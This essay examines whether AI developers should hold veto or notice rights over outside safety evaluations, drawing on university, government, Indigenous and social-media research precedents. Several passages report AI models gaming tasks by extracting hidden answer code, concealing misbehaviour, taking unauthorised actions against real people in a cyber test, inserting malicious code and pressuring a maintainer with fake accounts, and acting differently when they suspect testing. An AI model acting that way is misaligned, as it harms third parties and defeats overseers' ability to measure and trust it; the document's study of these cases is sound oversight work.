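OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the staff would check for confidential material and not judge conclusions about risk. METR says the review did not lead it to change its conclusions or tone, or to make any other changes it considered problematic. But OpenAI kept the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

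A later report was a better test of OpenAI's restraint because it was less flattering. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with its standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The cheating made the model's abilities almost impossible to measure. Its estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success.

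OpenAI still had the legal right to block the report's conclusions about risk, and it approved a text that also said the model had concealed misbehaviour. But the verdict was not damning, since METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the misbehaviour, and did not think the model was significantly more capable than other leading models.

### A critical review that Anthropic could have vetoed

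In February 2026, Anthropic published a report arguing that there was very little risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker one, would cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The main evidence was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found this evidence inadequate.

The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 49%. The survey's title and wording might also have encouraged low answers. Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed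 the model met the threshold.

METR learned in private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. In the summary of its original review, METR wrote that Anthropic had miscounted a missing response as a negative one, and it recommends that people read that version. METR also published an updated review without this criticism because it expected Anthropic to correct its report.

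This case is good evidence for the developers' claim that confidentiality helps outsiders find mistakes. METR could not have discovered the missing answer from the published report. Anthropic supplied the embarrassing information and then let METR publish its criticism.

The terms gave Anthropic plenty of opportunity to object. METR sent it a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and both versions of the review on 27 April. Anthropic could ask METR to remove sensitive information, and METR could then say that this had happened. Anthropic could also veto the whole review, because the process was still a pilot. It made no redactions and did not use the veto.

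METR was also free to say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. This gave the developer more reason not to veto publication, since readers waiting for the review would have noticed if it never appeared.

Anthropic had the same powers over a review of another of its risk reports that autumn. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that the company could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

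In these cases, developers with an approval right allowed substantial criticism. But METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in the spring, relying on evidence from outside the company's report, and METR's published evaluations of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol were also broadly reassuring about catastrophic risk. These cases are therefore weak evidence of what a developer would do with a report that called one of its best-selling models unsafe.

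### Indigenous communities' control over research

Some Indigenous communities also have the right to approve research, for reasons that have little to do with commerce. In Canada, the First Nations Information Governance Centre promotes four principles known as OCAP: ownership, control, access and possession. Under these principles, a First Nation collectively owns information about its people and may control research on them at every stage. Its members should have access to the data wherever it is, and ideally the community holds the data itself. In the United States, the Navajo Nation's research review board must approve manuscripts before researchers publish them.

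The best-known example of the harm that such rules aim to prevent is the case of the Havasupai, a small tribe whose land lies in the Grand Canyon. In the early 1990s, researchers from Arizona State University collected blood from members of the tribe, who understood that the project was about diabetes, although the consent form referred more broadly to behavioural and medical disorders. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration, and the migration research contradicted the tribe's own account of its origins.

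Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, learned about the other uses in 2003 at a doctoral student's presentation. The tribe sued, and in 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 of the tribe's members and return the remaining samples.

Findings can hurt a community even if researchers use the data only for the agreed purpose. In 1980, *The New York Times* reported a study of drinking in Barrow, an Iñupiat town in Alaska, under the headline "Alcohol Plagues Eskimos". As in the example of refugees and tuberculosis, output checking would not have helped. If the community had had a right of approval, it could at least have insisted on more context.

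The argument for review by a tribal board is strong because the people whom the findings may harm have less power than the researchers, and many of them never agreed to take part. Researchers have mistreated them before. A tribal board can represent them in a way that a university's ethics committee can't.

A tribal board protects the people being studied, but an AI developer with a veto may protect itself rather than the people the research is meant to help. The developer made the model, sells it and usually has far more money and better lawyers than the people who study it. If a safety result stays secret, the harm may fall on customers and strangers who have no say in the developer's decisions.

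The argument has limits even for Indigenous communities. Suppose researchers find that a company owned by a tribal government has polluted the community's water. Tribal officials might then use an approval right against the members they represent. They would be in much the same position as the AI developer, and governing an Indigenous community would not be a good reason to let them suppress the result.

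Some of the argument carries over to developers. The Havasupai had good reason to object when researchers used their blood for purposes the donors had not understood, and a developer could fairly object if a team with permission to study office work used its access to reconstruct the company's training methods. But this supports control over how researchers use their access, and that control should come before they do the work. A veto over the paper would have come too late to prevent much of what the Havasupai complained about.

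Canada's federal policy on research ethics offers a milder alternative for collaborative research. Under this policy, researchers should let community representatives take part in interpreting the data and review the findings before publication. If the researchers and the community disagree about the interpretation, the researchers should either let the community state its views or report the disagreement accurately. An AI developer could ask for the same treatment without claiming to be vulnerable.

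### The effect of an unused veto

The main objection to an approval right is that it can change a paper even if the developer never withholds approval. In the invented case, the team might write that the developer's safety tests "probably make the model look better behaved than it is in real use". One researcher, worried that the developer will block the whole paper over this sentence, changes it to say that the tests "may not capture all aspects of real use". The developer approves the new text unchanged. Everyone can then truthfully say that nothing was redacted or vetoed, but readers never learn about the stronger sentence.

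METR's assurances about its reports on OpenAI's models therefore can't settle the matter, even if they are accurate, because they concern changes made in response to the review. Self-censorship happens before the review, and researchers may not notice it in themselves. The need to stay on good terms with developers also causes it. METR admits that it left some unflattering claims that were weakly supported or marginal out of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which the companies had no right to approve. But a veto gives evaluators an additional, stronger reason to be cautious, because they could lose the whole report.

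Who reviews the report also matters. An engineer can recognise a trade secret, and a lawyer can say whether the contract protects it. If review is meant only to protect confidential information, it is harder to see why OpenAI's communications staff, whose work includes looking after the company's reputation, should have to approve the report.

A broader criticism applies to any arrangement in which evaluators see evidence they can't publish. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. The science of whether humans could lose control of AI is young, and other researchers need to see the evidence to improve on it. But this is an argument against secrecy in general, and a developer with only a right to redact could cause the same problem.

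Developers can reply that the record is better than the objection suggests. METR has published an account of a model's cheating and a list of flaws in a company's risk report, both under terms that let the developer block publication. A developer that blocked a critical report might also lose the cooperation of respected evaluators, and customers might give less weight to the evaluations it did allow. On this view, the veto is a last resort that a sensible company would hardly ever use.

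Supporters of developer approval can add that no contract can list everything that needs protection. An evaluator with wide access might come across a customer's security problem, an unannounced product or advice from the company's lawyers. If the contract left one of these out, only a general veto would cover it. This is a serious point, but it justifies a broad right to remove unexpected secrets from a report, not a right to stop the report because of its conclusions.

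In October 2026, Anthropic accepted much narrower terms, giving up its right to veto METR's reports but keeping the right to require redactions in predefined categories such as customer data and model architecture, according to Dmytro Syzov's Ukrainian article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look “Under the Hood”* (2026). Under the same arrangement, six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. This is one company's choice, made after a run of embarrassing incidents in the industry, but Anthropic gave the evaluators more access while giving up the veto.

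## The case for advance notice and a fixed delay without a veto

Universities have long offered corporate sponsors terms much like those Anthropic accepted from METR in October 2026. The sponsor sees a paper before publication, may comment on it, and can have its confidential information removed. When a fixed period ends, the researchers publish, whether or not the sponsor likes the result.

Supporters of this position agree with developers that an early reader can be useful. OpenAI, for example, warned METR about a possible bug in a model under test, which is the kind of information outsiders need. The two sides disagree about what should happen when the data holder objects or doesn't reply. If the holder doesn't reply, an approval clause such as OpenAI's prevents publication, whereas a notice period allows it once the period ends.

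### University contracts with sponsors

Harvard University's *Policy on Publications* (2011) allows sponsors to review a manuscript for up to 30 days, and for another 30 when necessary, before publication goes ahead. Sponsors can use the time to comment or to look for patentable inventions, uses of their name and accidental disclosure of their confidential information. They may not demand changes unilaterally, although the lead researcher must delete anything that an earlier confidentiality agreement protects. The same time limits apply to conference talks, but researchers remain free to discuss their results informally with students and colleagues.

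Suppose the team in the invented case sends its draft to the developer on 1 March under these terms. The developer asks the team to remove the unpublished design details, and the team has to agree because it promised to keep them confidential. The developer also objects that suppressing the pattern damaged the model generally, and the team decides how to respond. With an extension, the developer has until 30 April. After that, the team publishes the paper with both figures and whatever it has concluded about the developer's safety tests.

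Other universities allow somewhat longer. The review period is "usually 30-90 days" in the University of Calgary's *Publications and Sponsored Research Guidelines* and up to 90 days in Vanderbilt University's *Part III University Principles and Policies*. A rule in the Ohio Administrative Code lets a public university agree to give a sponsor up to 120 days to comment, though the author need not accept the comments.

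The longest delays are for patents, because publishing an invention before applying for a patent can destroy the right to one. Calgary allows up to six months to protect intellectual property, and Vanderbilt can add six months to its 90 days. But a finding that a model breaks more rules when it doesn't detect a test is not an invention. A developer could reasonably ask for time to read the paper, check it for secrets and prepare a reply, and it is hard to see why that should take six months.

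The University of Oregon's *Proprietary Research* (2012) gives sponsors 60 days to comment on a paper and check it for their proprietary data, or 90 days in total if there is also something to patent. It rejects any sponsor's power of "veto or censorship" and doesn't let sponsors stop researchers from naming them. A developer working with Oregon therefore couldn't insist that a critical paper call it only "a leading AI company".

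Oregon also makes sponsors label proprietary data before they hand it over. This makes it harder for a sponsor to claim that something is secret only after seeing the researchers' results. An AI developer could label its design documents in this way, but it couldn't have labelled the 15% figure, which did not exist until the team ran its experiment.

The ban on restrictions has exceptions. Oregon has a quick procedure for approving limits that protect tribal cultural resources, people's identities, endangered species or the contents of standardised tests. A sponsor that wants any other restriction must go through a committee, made up mainly of academics, which considers whether the research would still benefit the public. The university's vice president for research makes the final decision.

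Harvard's reasons for limiting delay mostly concern academic careers. Results go stale, a competing group may publish first, and students may have to wait for their degrees. Professors' associations have also pressed for protection. The American Association of University Professors' book-length *Recommended Principles to Guide Academy-Industry Relationships* (2014) covers ways to secure academic freedom in publishing and offers wording for faculty handbooks. The Canadian Association of University Teachers' *Guiding Principles for University Collaborations* (2012) would allow delays of up to 60 days, and only for a compelling reason.

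CAUT also wants contracts to recognise researchers' "absolute right" to disclose any risks to the public they discover in their work. Harvard makes a narrower exception for medical studies that involve several institutions. The lead centre may usually publish first, within about 18 months, but a Harvard researcher can go ahead alone to warn people about an urgent and significant danger to health or safety. Such exceptions would matter in AI too, because even 30 days' silence might be too long if a team found that a model on sale was giving dangerous medical advice.

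### The American export rule

Universities in the United States have a legal reason to refuse vetoes. American export regulations restrict the transfer of some technology and software to other countries, and sharing them with a foreign student in an American laboratory can count as an export. Technology and software from fundamental research are exempt if the researchers intend to publish them. Section 734.8 of the regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, defines which prepublication reviews are compatible with that intention.

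A sponsor may review a paper solely to make sure it doesn't inadvertently reveal proprietary information the sponsor supplied. A review solely to protect patent rights is also acceptable if it causes only a temporary delay. If researchers accept other restrictions on publication, their results lose the exemption until those restrictions expire or are lifted.

This distinguishes what a developer gives researchers from what they find. In the invented case, the developer supplied the model and the design details, so it could check the paper for those details without affecting the exemption. It did not supply the 15% figure. OpenAI's publication clause requires approval even for papers that contain nothing confidential, which goes well beyond either kind of permitted review.

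The case for a right to comment is less clear, because a sponsor that comments on the conclusions is no longer checking only for secrets. Harvard still allows comments, and it cites its time limits to support its position that the vast majority of its research is fundamental. Presumably a comment that the author may ignore does not count as a restriction.

Universities read the rule strictly. According to Florida International University's *Controlled Information & Fundamental Research*, a sponsor's general requirement to withhold a paper "pending review" would disqualify a project, and so would a review that takes longer than reasonably needed to check for proprietary data. Unofficial restrictions count as much as written ones, so a professor's private promise to wait for a company's approval would also disqualify the project.

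The rule doesn't prohibit vetoes. A university that accepted one would have to work out whether export controls applied to the results and who could see them. ASU (Arizona State University) warns its researchers that this would take "substantial administrative effort" and could lead to penalties. Much technology needs no export licence for most destinations, so the burden would vary. The exemption also covers only the results of research, not technology that a company releases to enable the research, so model weights would not become exempt just because a university was studying them.

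### Early sight for government departments

Public data holders often want to see papers early, and not always to protect data. In autumn 2016 the Department for Education told users of the National Pupil Database, which holds records on almost 20 million pupils, to show it their research 48 hours before publication. The department originally said it didn't want policy officials and press officers to be "caught off guard", according to Dickens in *Government cancels rule forcing academics to show research two days before publication*.

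Research groups had recently used the database to respond quickly to a government plan for new grammar schools, which select pupils by ability. Their findings cast doubt on the claim that the plan would improve social mobility. Under the new rule, if an organisation published without giving two days' warning, the department could ban it from using the data or tell it to delete what it had published. Academics feared that this would end rapid scrutiny of government policy.

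The department retreated after about a month. In *UK Statistics Authority correspondence on Access to Educational Attainment Data*, its director of data, Bell (2016), apologised for the confusion. Researchers would now give two working days' notice where possible, with a general description of the work but not the findings. If a public debate was moving too fast for that, they could tell the department as early as possible.

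This version of notice lets officials check that a project has stayed within its approved purpose without letting them read its conclusions. Notice may not have mattered much to them. Stephen Gorard, an education professor at Durham University, told Dickens that he had started sending the department everything he wrote using the database, up to two years before publication, and had never received an acknowledgement.

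The concession does not cover every dataset. Under the Department for Education's April 2026 rules, two working days' notice is still the norm for data shared under the department's own legislation. For data shared under the Digital Economy Act, researchers must send the department a copy of the cleared output before publication. The notice period is 72 hours for a survey of parents about childcare, five working days for records that link education to later employment, and ten working days for two studies that follow children and young people. The notice rules for these datasets give the department no power to change or stop the work.

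The Ministry of Justice's *Data sharing guidance for researchers seeking permission for secure access to data* (2025) sets much the same terms as those for linked school and justice records. It covers several kinds of justice data, including the court, prison and probation records linked by the Data First programme. At least two weeks before release, researchers must send the ministry anything they intend to make public, and the ministry may interfere only to meet its legal duties. It also expects researchers to publish, and anyone who doesn't plan to must explain why before getting access.

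Two weeks gives a minister's press office plenty of time to prepare for bad news. That may annoy researchers, but it doesn't change their findings, and a department that has read a paper properly may respond to it better.

OpenSAFELY's arrangement for patient records gives a government department the final decision on publication. Under its *Publication of results policy*, last updated in March 2026, a paper goes through a second review after output checking. Two members of the Bennett Institute, the Oxford group behind the platform, comment on a draft whose results and conclusions are already final. The project's leader must respond but may decline every suggestion, so this stage resembles notice. The Department of Health and Social Care must then formally approve the paper, and if the authors change it after approval, they must submit it again.

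The review exists because family doctors' representatives made independent advice on each paper a condition of supporting the use of their records (Mehrkar, 2024, *Clinical Data Publication, Advisory and Support Team (Clinical DATAPAST)*). The advisers were not to censor evidence of poor care, but they were to consider whether criticism of services was justified and whether its wording might cause patients or staff unnecessary anxiety. Mehrkar listed as one advantage of having no review that researchers would not suspect advisers of trying to suppress analyses that reflected badly on doctors.

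The system also had no deadline that forced an answer. OpenSAFELY's *The Clinical DATAPAST Function* told researchers to expect the advisers' comments in two to four weeks and a decision from NHS England, which had the final say at the time, typically within two more. That makes four to six weeks, plus the authors' own time. In December 2024 OpenSAFELY (2024) thanked users for their patience with delays and said only that it would reply as soon as possible. Such delays can happen even when nobody dislikes a paper, but if researchers can't publish without an answer, a backlog has the same effect as a refusal for as long as it lasts.

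Other NHS data comes with fewer conditions. The SDE Network's *SDE summary acknowledgements and publications policy*, which covers a group of secure enclaves for health research, requires review before submission only if a project's access agreement does.

### Coordinated disclosure

Computer-security researchers use deadlines to get vendors to fix flaws. If a researcher finds a flaw in a web browser and publishes it at once, criminals can exploit it before a fix exists. If the researcher tells only the vendor and waits, the vendor may put off the repair for years, while anyone else who has found the flaw goes on using it. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the researcher tells the vendor privately and sets a publication date. Users are safer until that date, and the vendor has a reason to hurry.

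Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted the best-known deadline, 90 days, in 2014. The CERT Coordination Center, an older American organisation that handles reports of flaws, normally waits 45 days. Neither number comes from a precise calculation. Ninety days gives a large company time to write, test and distribute most fixes, but is short enough that the company can't put off the work until the next year.

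A rigid deadline can cause harm. In January 2015 Google's Project Zero published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft was due to release its fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft objected that this could hurt customers. The next month Google introduced a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors that had already scheduled a fix. This dealt with the problem without letting vendors postpone publication indefinitely, because they had to set a release date to get the extra time.

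*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and 33 co-authors, proposes a similar system for AI. As Farid Johnson, policy director of the Knight Institute, describes the paper, many researchers who find flaws in AI systems never report them, partly because they lack legal protection, and others tell only one developer about a flaw that affects many. The paper argues that developers should offer safe harbours, which protect independent researchers from legal action, and supports a central system for disclosing flaws. Such a system would make a deadline more useful, because giving one company 90 days' notice doesn't help other companies with the same flaw.

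The comparison with software has limits. A software vendor can usually fix faulty code and send out an update, but an AI developer may have to retrain its model and still not be sure the problem is gone. If anyone can download the weights, old copies will also stay in use.

The need for time to make a fix also justifies holding back some parts of a paper more than others. In the invented case, holding back the instructions for suppressing the pattern might prevent misuse, but doing the same with the finding that the developer's safety tests make the model look safer than it is would protect hardly anyone except the developer. Criminals gain little from that finding, and customers would want to know it before they trust the model with their payroll.

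Security researchers are also more independent than outside users of model weights. Someone who buys a phone can look for flaws in it without asking the manufacturer, and can do the same with next year's phone. A team that studies weights needs the developer's permission each time. A deadline guarantees that the team can publish its current paper, but the developer may still refuse access for the next one.

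### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In 2026 METR tried a notice period with four AI developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models between 16 February and 16 March. They also gave it information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public Frontier Risk Report. It sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date, as notice rather than a request for approval, and made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

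None of the companies had a right to approve this public report. They had to decide which of their information was confidential before METR wrote the final text, so they could not read it first and then declare awkward sentences confidential. The separation was imperfect, because the private reports could have given a company a good idea of what the public one would say. But METR did publish a conclusion the companies probably disliked, that AI agents inside them could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations.

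The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR stated publicly that nothing important to its conclusions was missing apart from the omissions noted in the report, but readers have to trust its judgement about what was important.

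A more serious weakness was that any company could withdraw before it approved the release of non-public information, and METR would not tell readers. Since the private reports came before that approval, a company could apparently have read METR's assessment of it and then withdrawn.

Suppose five developers enter a study of how often their models break rules, and the rates are 2%, 3%, 3%, 4% and 18%. The average is 6%. If the developer with the worst model leaves, the average falls to 3% without anyone vetoing the report or changing its wording, and readers don't know that anything has changed.

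METR offered silent exit partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It called the absence of an approval right a "meaningful improvement" on earlier arrangements, but acknowledged that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. Both judgements seem fair, since the notice period prevented any company from blocking the industry-wide report, but silent exit let each company keep itself out of the report.

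### Delay, pressure and disputed secrets

A 90-day notice period can make a report on AI outdated before it is published. METR published its report on 19 May, 64 days after its period of access ended, and the companies had the draft for only one week of that time. If they had received the draft on the same date but with 90 days' notice, the report would have come out on 10 August. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) shows that METR had by then published its evaluation of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the companies could have dismissed the earlier report as out of date.

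Some findings still matter after a model is no longer sold. If a developer's safety tests gave misleading results for one model, they may do so for the next, and the developer ought to show that it has fixed the tests. But customers choosing a model want to know about the one on sale. Suppose a developer sells a model for 180 days and a team spends the first 60 studying it. A 90-day notice period leaves customers 30 days to use the findings while the model is still on sale. A 30-day period leaves 90 days, and a one-week period leaves 113.

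This is a good argument against copying software's 90-day limit, but a weaker one against notice periods in general. A developer that has given a team access to its model already knows what the team is studying, and its engineers should be able to read a paper within a few weeks. If a dangerous method needs more time, the team could publish the result first and the method later.

Pressure is harder to deal with, because a company doesn't need a veto to influence a paper. Over 30 days, the authors might hear from the developer's engineers, then its lawyers, then the executive who decides who gets access to the next model. METR faced no veto over the Frontier Risk Report, but it still tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies and was slow to challenge their redactions. The Department for Education's threat in 2016 was cruder, but it also relied on researchers' need for data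 in the future.

With a notice period instead of a veto, researchers risk losing the developer's goodwill rather than the whole paper. Some of the developer's comments will also be right, and changing a conclusion in response to a good objection isn't censorship. Readers could better judge whether that was the reason for a change if they saw the exchange. In 2024 OpenSAFELY planned to publish its advisers' comments and the researchers' replies, whether or not NHS England approved the paper.

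A deadline is least helpful when the two sides disagree about what is confidential. The developer might say that the 15% figure reveals how it trained the model, and the team might reject that claim. Harvard's researchers have to delete whatever their agreement protects, but somebody must decide what the agreement means. The developer could use that power to recover much of its veto by calling unwelcome results confidential, while researchers eager to publish may disclose a real trade secret if the decision is left to them.

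## The case for a decision by an independent body

When a developer calls a result a trade secret and the research team disagrees, neither is a good judge because both have a stake in the outcome. A third party could review the developer's confidential documents, hear both sides and decide, much as the UK Statistics Authority would rule on omitted details under its draft criteria.

In the invented case, a panel would tell the team to remove the unpublished design details, which the developer had supplied in confidence. It would ask the developer to explain how a competitor could learn anything about the model's training from the 15% figure, and if the developer couldn't, the figure would stay. The panel would have no say over the conclusion about the developer's safety tests, because the conclusion contains no secret. The instructions for suppressing the pattern would be the hardest to judge,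 because the panel would have to weigh the risk of misuse against other researchers' need to check the result.

### King and Persily's two groups of academics

The best-known plan for such a body comes from research on social media. To study a company's data properly, researchers often need to know about its systems, policies and plans. Companies share this knowledge with employees and consultants, but not with people who are free to publish without approval, such as outside academics. *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* (King and Persily, 2019) therefore proposes two separate groups of academics, one with the knowledge and the other with the freedom to publish.

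The company first agrees to a broad subject, such as the effect of social media on elections. The company and the charitable foundations that pay for the research then appoint the co-chairs of a commission, who choose the other members. The company can make suggestions at this stage but has no vote.

Some members of the commission then sign confidentiality agreements. They can see whatever data the subject requires and question the company's staff. In return, they give up the right to publish anything based on this access, at least without the company's approval, and they can't apply for the project's grants. King and Persily cite this sacrifice as one reason to recruit only senior scholars.

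Once these members understand the company's data, they work out which questions researchers could study with it and announce an open competition. Other academics review the proposals for scientific merit and ethics, but the commission makes the final choice because it knows things the reviewers don't, such as whether a proposal touches on a secret lawsuit. The winners receive data under a contract the commission has already negotiated, and they can publish without the company's approval. If the company withholds information the commission needs, the commission must say so publicly and doesn't need permission to do so.

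The commission removes secrets from the material before researchers receive it, when there are no results yet that anyone could want to suppress. This is the plan's main advantage over a veto, but it would be hard to copy with model weights. A team might discover a design secret while studying a model's activations, and a commission can't remove that in advance the way it can leave a column out of a dataset. An AI version of the commission would therefore also have to read disputed passages at the end.

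The company keeps considerable power at the start. It helps choose the co-chairs and the subject, and it can intervene if a project would break the law, interfere with a lawsuit, violate privacy, or compromise proprietary information or its "competitive standing". An AI developer could interpret that last ground broadly, since a paper showing that its model breaks rules would probably help its competitors. King and Persily argue that no company would share data without these rights, and that the commission could expose a company that abused them. Much AI safety testing is designed solely to evaluate a company's own actions, and they concede that few companies would help with such research unless they could learn from it how to improve their products.

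### Social Science One and the missing data

King and Persily founded Social Science One to carry out the plan, with Facebook as its first partner. They developed the model a few days after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic broke an agreement with Facebook that barred him from selling its users' data. Eight foundations with very different politics pooled their money so that none of them could steer a particular study.

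The first large dataset was supposed to describe the web links that people shared on Facebook. On 27 August 2019, eight days after King and Persily's article appeared, the foundations complained that the 83 scholars they were funding had received only part of the promised data. Some could not complete their research. Nelson (2019) explained in *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* that the foundations recommended winding down the project if Facebook didn't deliver by 30 September. Her council, which handled the grants, stopped reviewing new proposals and promised to pay the existing researchers in full whether or not the data arrived.

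The full dataset did not arrive that autumn. On 11 December, Social Science One's European advisory committee, joined by King and Persily, called the situation "untenable". More than a year and a half after the project began, researchers had only a reduced dataset of very limited scientific value, and the foundations had begun to withdraw.

Facebook may have been unable to share the data rather than unwilling. The foundations themselves blamed technical and legal difficulties that nobody had fully understood at the outset. But the committee asked Facebook, Google and Twitter to write down which laws they thought prevented them from sharing data, which suggests that it still couldn't tell a real legal obstacle from an excuse.

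The episode is mixed evidence for an independent body. King and Persily criticised their partner in public, as they had said the commission would. That was more than a developer's own reviewers would have done, but it didn't produce the data. The commission could choose the researchers who would study Facebook and protect their right to publish, but it had no way to make Facebook give them the data.

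Ethan Zuckerman, host of the podcast episode Reimagining the Internet's *Does Facebook change your politics?*, said that researchers discovered only through their own work that the data Facebook did release might not be everything the company had claimed. King and Persily had expected the commission to vouch for the data, and the December statement had already asked for outside auditors to verify it. AI research would need a similar check. Even if a panel protected every word of a paper on a model's weights, the paper would still mislead customers if the developer had supplied a different version from the one it sells.

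### The 2020 election study

In early 2020 the heads of Social Science One asked Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University to lead a study of how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's American presidential election. The two chose 15 more academics to work alongside the company's researchers. Facebook (2020) promised not to pay the academics or restrict their questions and conclusions.

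This time no commission stood between the company and the researchers. The academics proposed the studies, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, could reject a design only if it was illegal, infeasible or a threat to privacy, according to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. The lead academics also controlled the analysis and the text. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta could not block any result. The researchers paid some users to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the vote, and found effects close to zero on political polarisation. The team had registered its analysis plan before it had any data, so readers could check whether it had dropped an awkward outcome.

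Meta paid for the research and kept the raw data. The academics could have seen data on individual users if they had become temporary employees, but they refused in order to stay independent. Instead, they checked code and watched on shared screens while Meta's researchers ran the analyses. Meta also reviewed the work for breaches of privacy and of its legal obligations. For example, when the academics later wanted to present unfinished papers at conferences, they had to submit their slides to Meta's privacy reviewers.

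The Meta 2020 US election research project had an unusual safeguard, an independent observer with no power over the research. This rapporteur, Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, attended 350 online meetings, read drafts and emails, and carried out 41 interviews. In a commentary in *Science*, he judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy. But he did not think other projects should copy the arrangement, because the academics had only "independence by permission". He discusses the commentary in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023).

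Wagner's examples show how much a company can influence research without changing a manuscript. Meta refused to give one group individual-level data on who was connected to whom. After *Science* had accepted the group's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that network data would have been possible. It turned out that another team in the project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had withheld something or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer more.

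Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers recommended starting with experiments that changed what users saw, and they had told Wagner that these would probably show the smallest effects. These experiments were also the quickest to analyse, which was an innocent reason to put them first. Whatever the reason, the first headlines were favourable to Facebook. Meta's president of global affairs, Clegg (2023), in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, presented the findings as further evidence that the company's platforms alone do little to polarise people. Wagner thought that Clegg had claimed more than the papers showed. The academics had at least persuaded Meta not to release the statement before the papers came out.

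The academic leads defended the project, though they did not call it ideal. Stroud told Zuckerman that only a platform can change its algorithm for some users and not others, so researchers who want to study the algorithm's effects have to work with the company. She said the academics had a lot of freedom in choosing topics, but she accepted that such research depends on companies' willingness to take part. In Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023), Tucker called the findings a "huge illustration" of the value of making platforms' data available to outsiders.

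Two other members of the team, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), reject the stronger charge that they let industry control how the studies coded their variables, in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*. The critics' answer, *Reply to González-Bailón et al*, argues that relying on a platform's own categories makes findings hard to replicate. It also raises Meta's emergency "break glass" measures around the election. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* (Heiss and Freiling, 2026) reports that Facebook changed its algorithm significantly while the study was under way, and that researchers on one study have acknowledged this could have affected their results.

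The academics did publish findings unfavourable to Meta. Stroud reported that audiences for political news on Facebook were much more divided by ideology than earlier studies had found for web browsing, scoring about 0.3 to 0.55 on a segregation index, compared with about 0.1. The academics' control over the text seems to have worked. The remaining doubts concern what Meta let them study and whether they saw all the relevant data, and a panel that ruled only on finished papers would not have settled those either.

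A rapporteur might be more useful than a panel for some problems. If authors softened a sentence in advance to avoid trouble with the developer, nobody would dispute it, so a panel would never hear of it. A rapporteur who had sat in on the team's meetings might notice and report it. The drawback is the time required, which in Wagner's case was more than 500 hours of observation.

### A government institute as the outside body

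Governments have begun to set up bodies with the technical staff that a university commission might lack. The UK AI Security Institute runs its own tests on developers' models and publishes results, including some that embarrass them.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute discovered that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had targeted real people and organisations on the internet. The institute had run the test 122 times on seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against these targets, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue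 actions*). The project's developer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), which the institute published in October, gave a fuller account. Mythos 5 had also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test, the model attacked just as often. Yet when the researchers asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but were also more likely to say that they were being tested, so it is unclear how they would behave if they thought the situation was real.

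In September, Anthropic had said that it would assess the transcripts of the incident itself. It responded in its own publication, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Readers could therefore compare the institute's interpretation with the developer's, which they can't do when a draft is revised to address a developer's objections and the objections aren't published.

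This case doesn't show that a state body will always publish bad news about a developer. Anthropic agreed that the behaviour was bad, so it remains unclear what would happen if a developer fought a finding. The incident would also have been hard to keep quiet, because somebody outside had already received the malicious code. And publication alone doesn't reveal what a developer was entitled to see or remove beforehand, which readers need to know for a government report just as they do for one of METR's.

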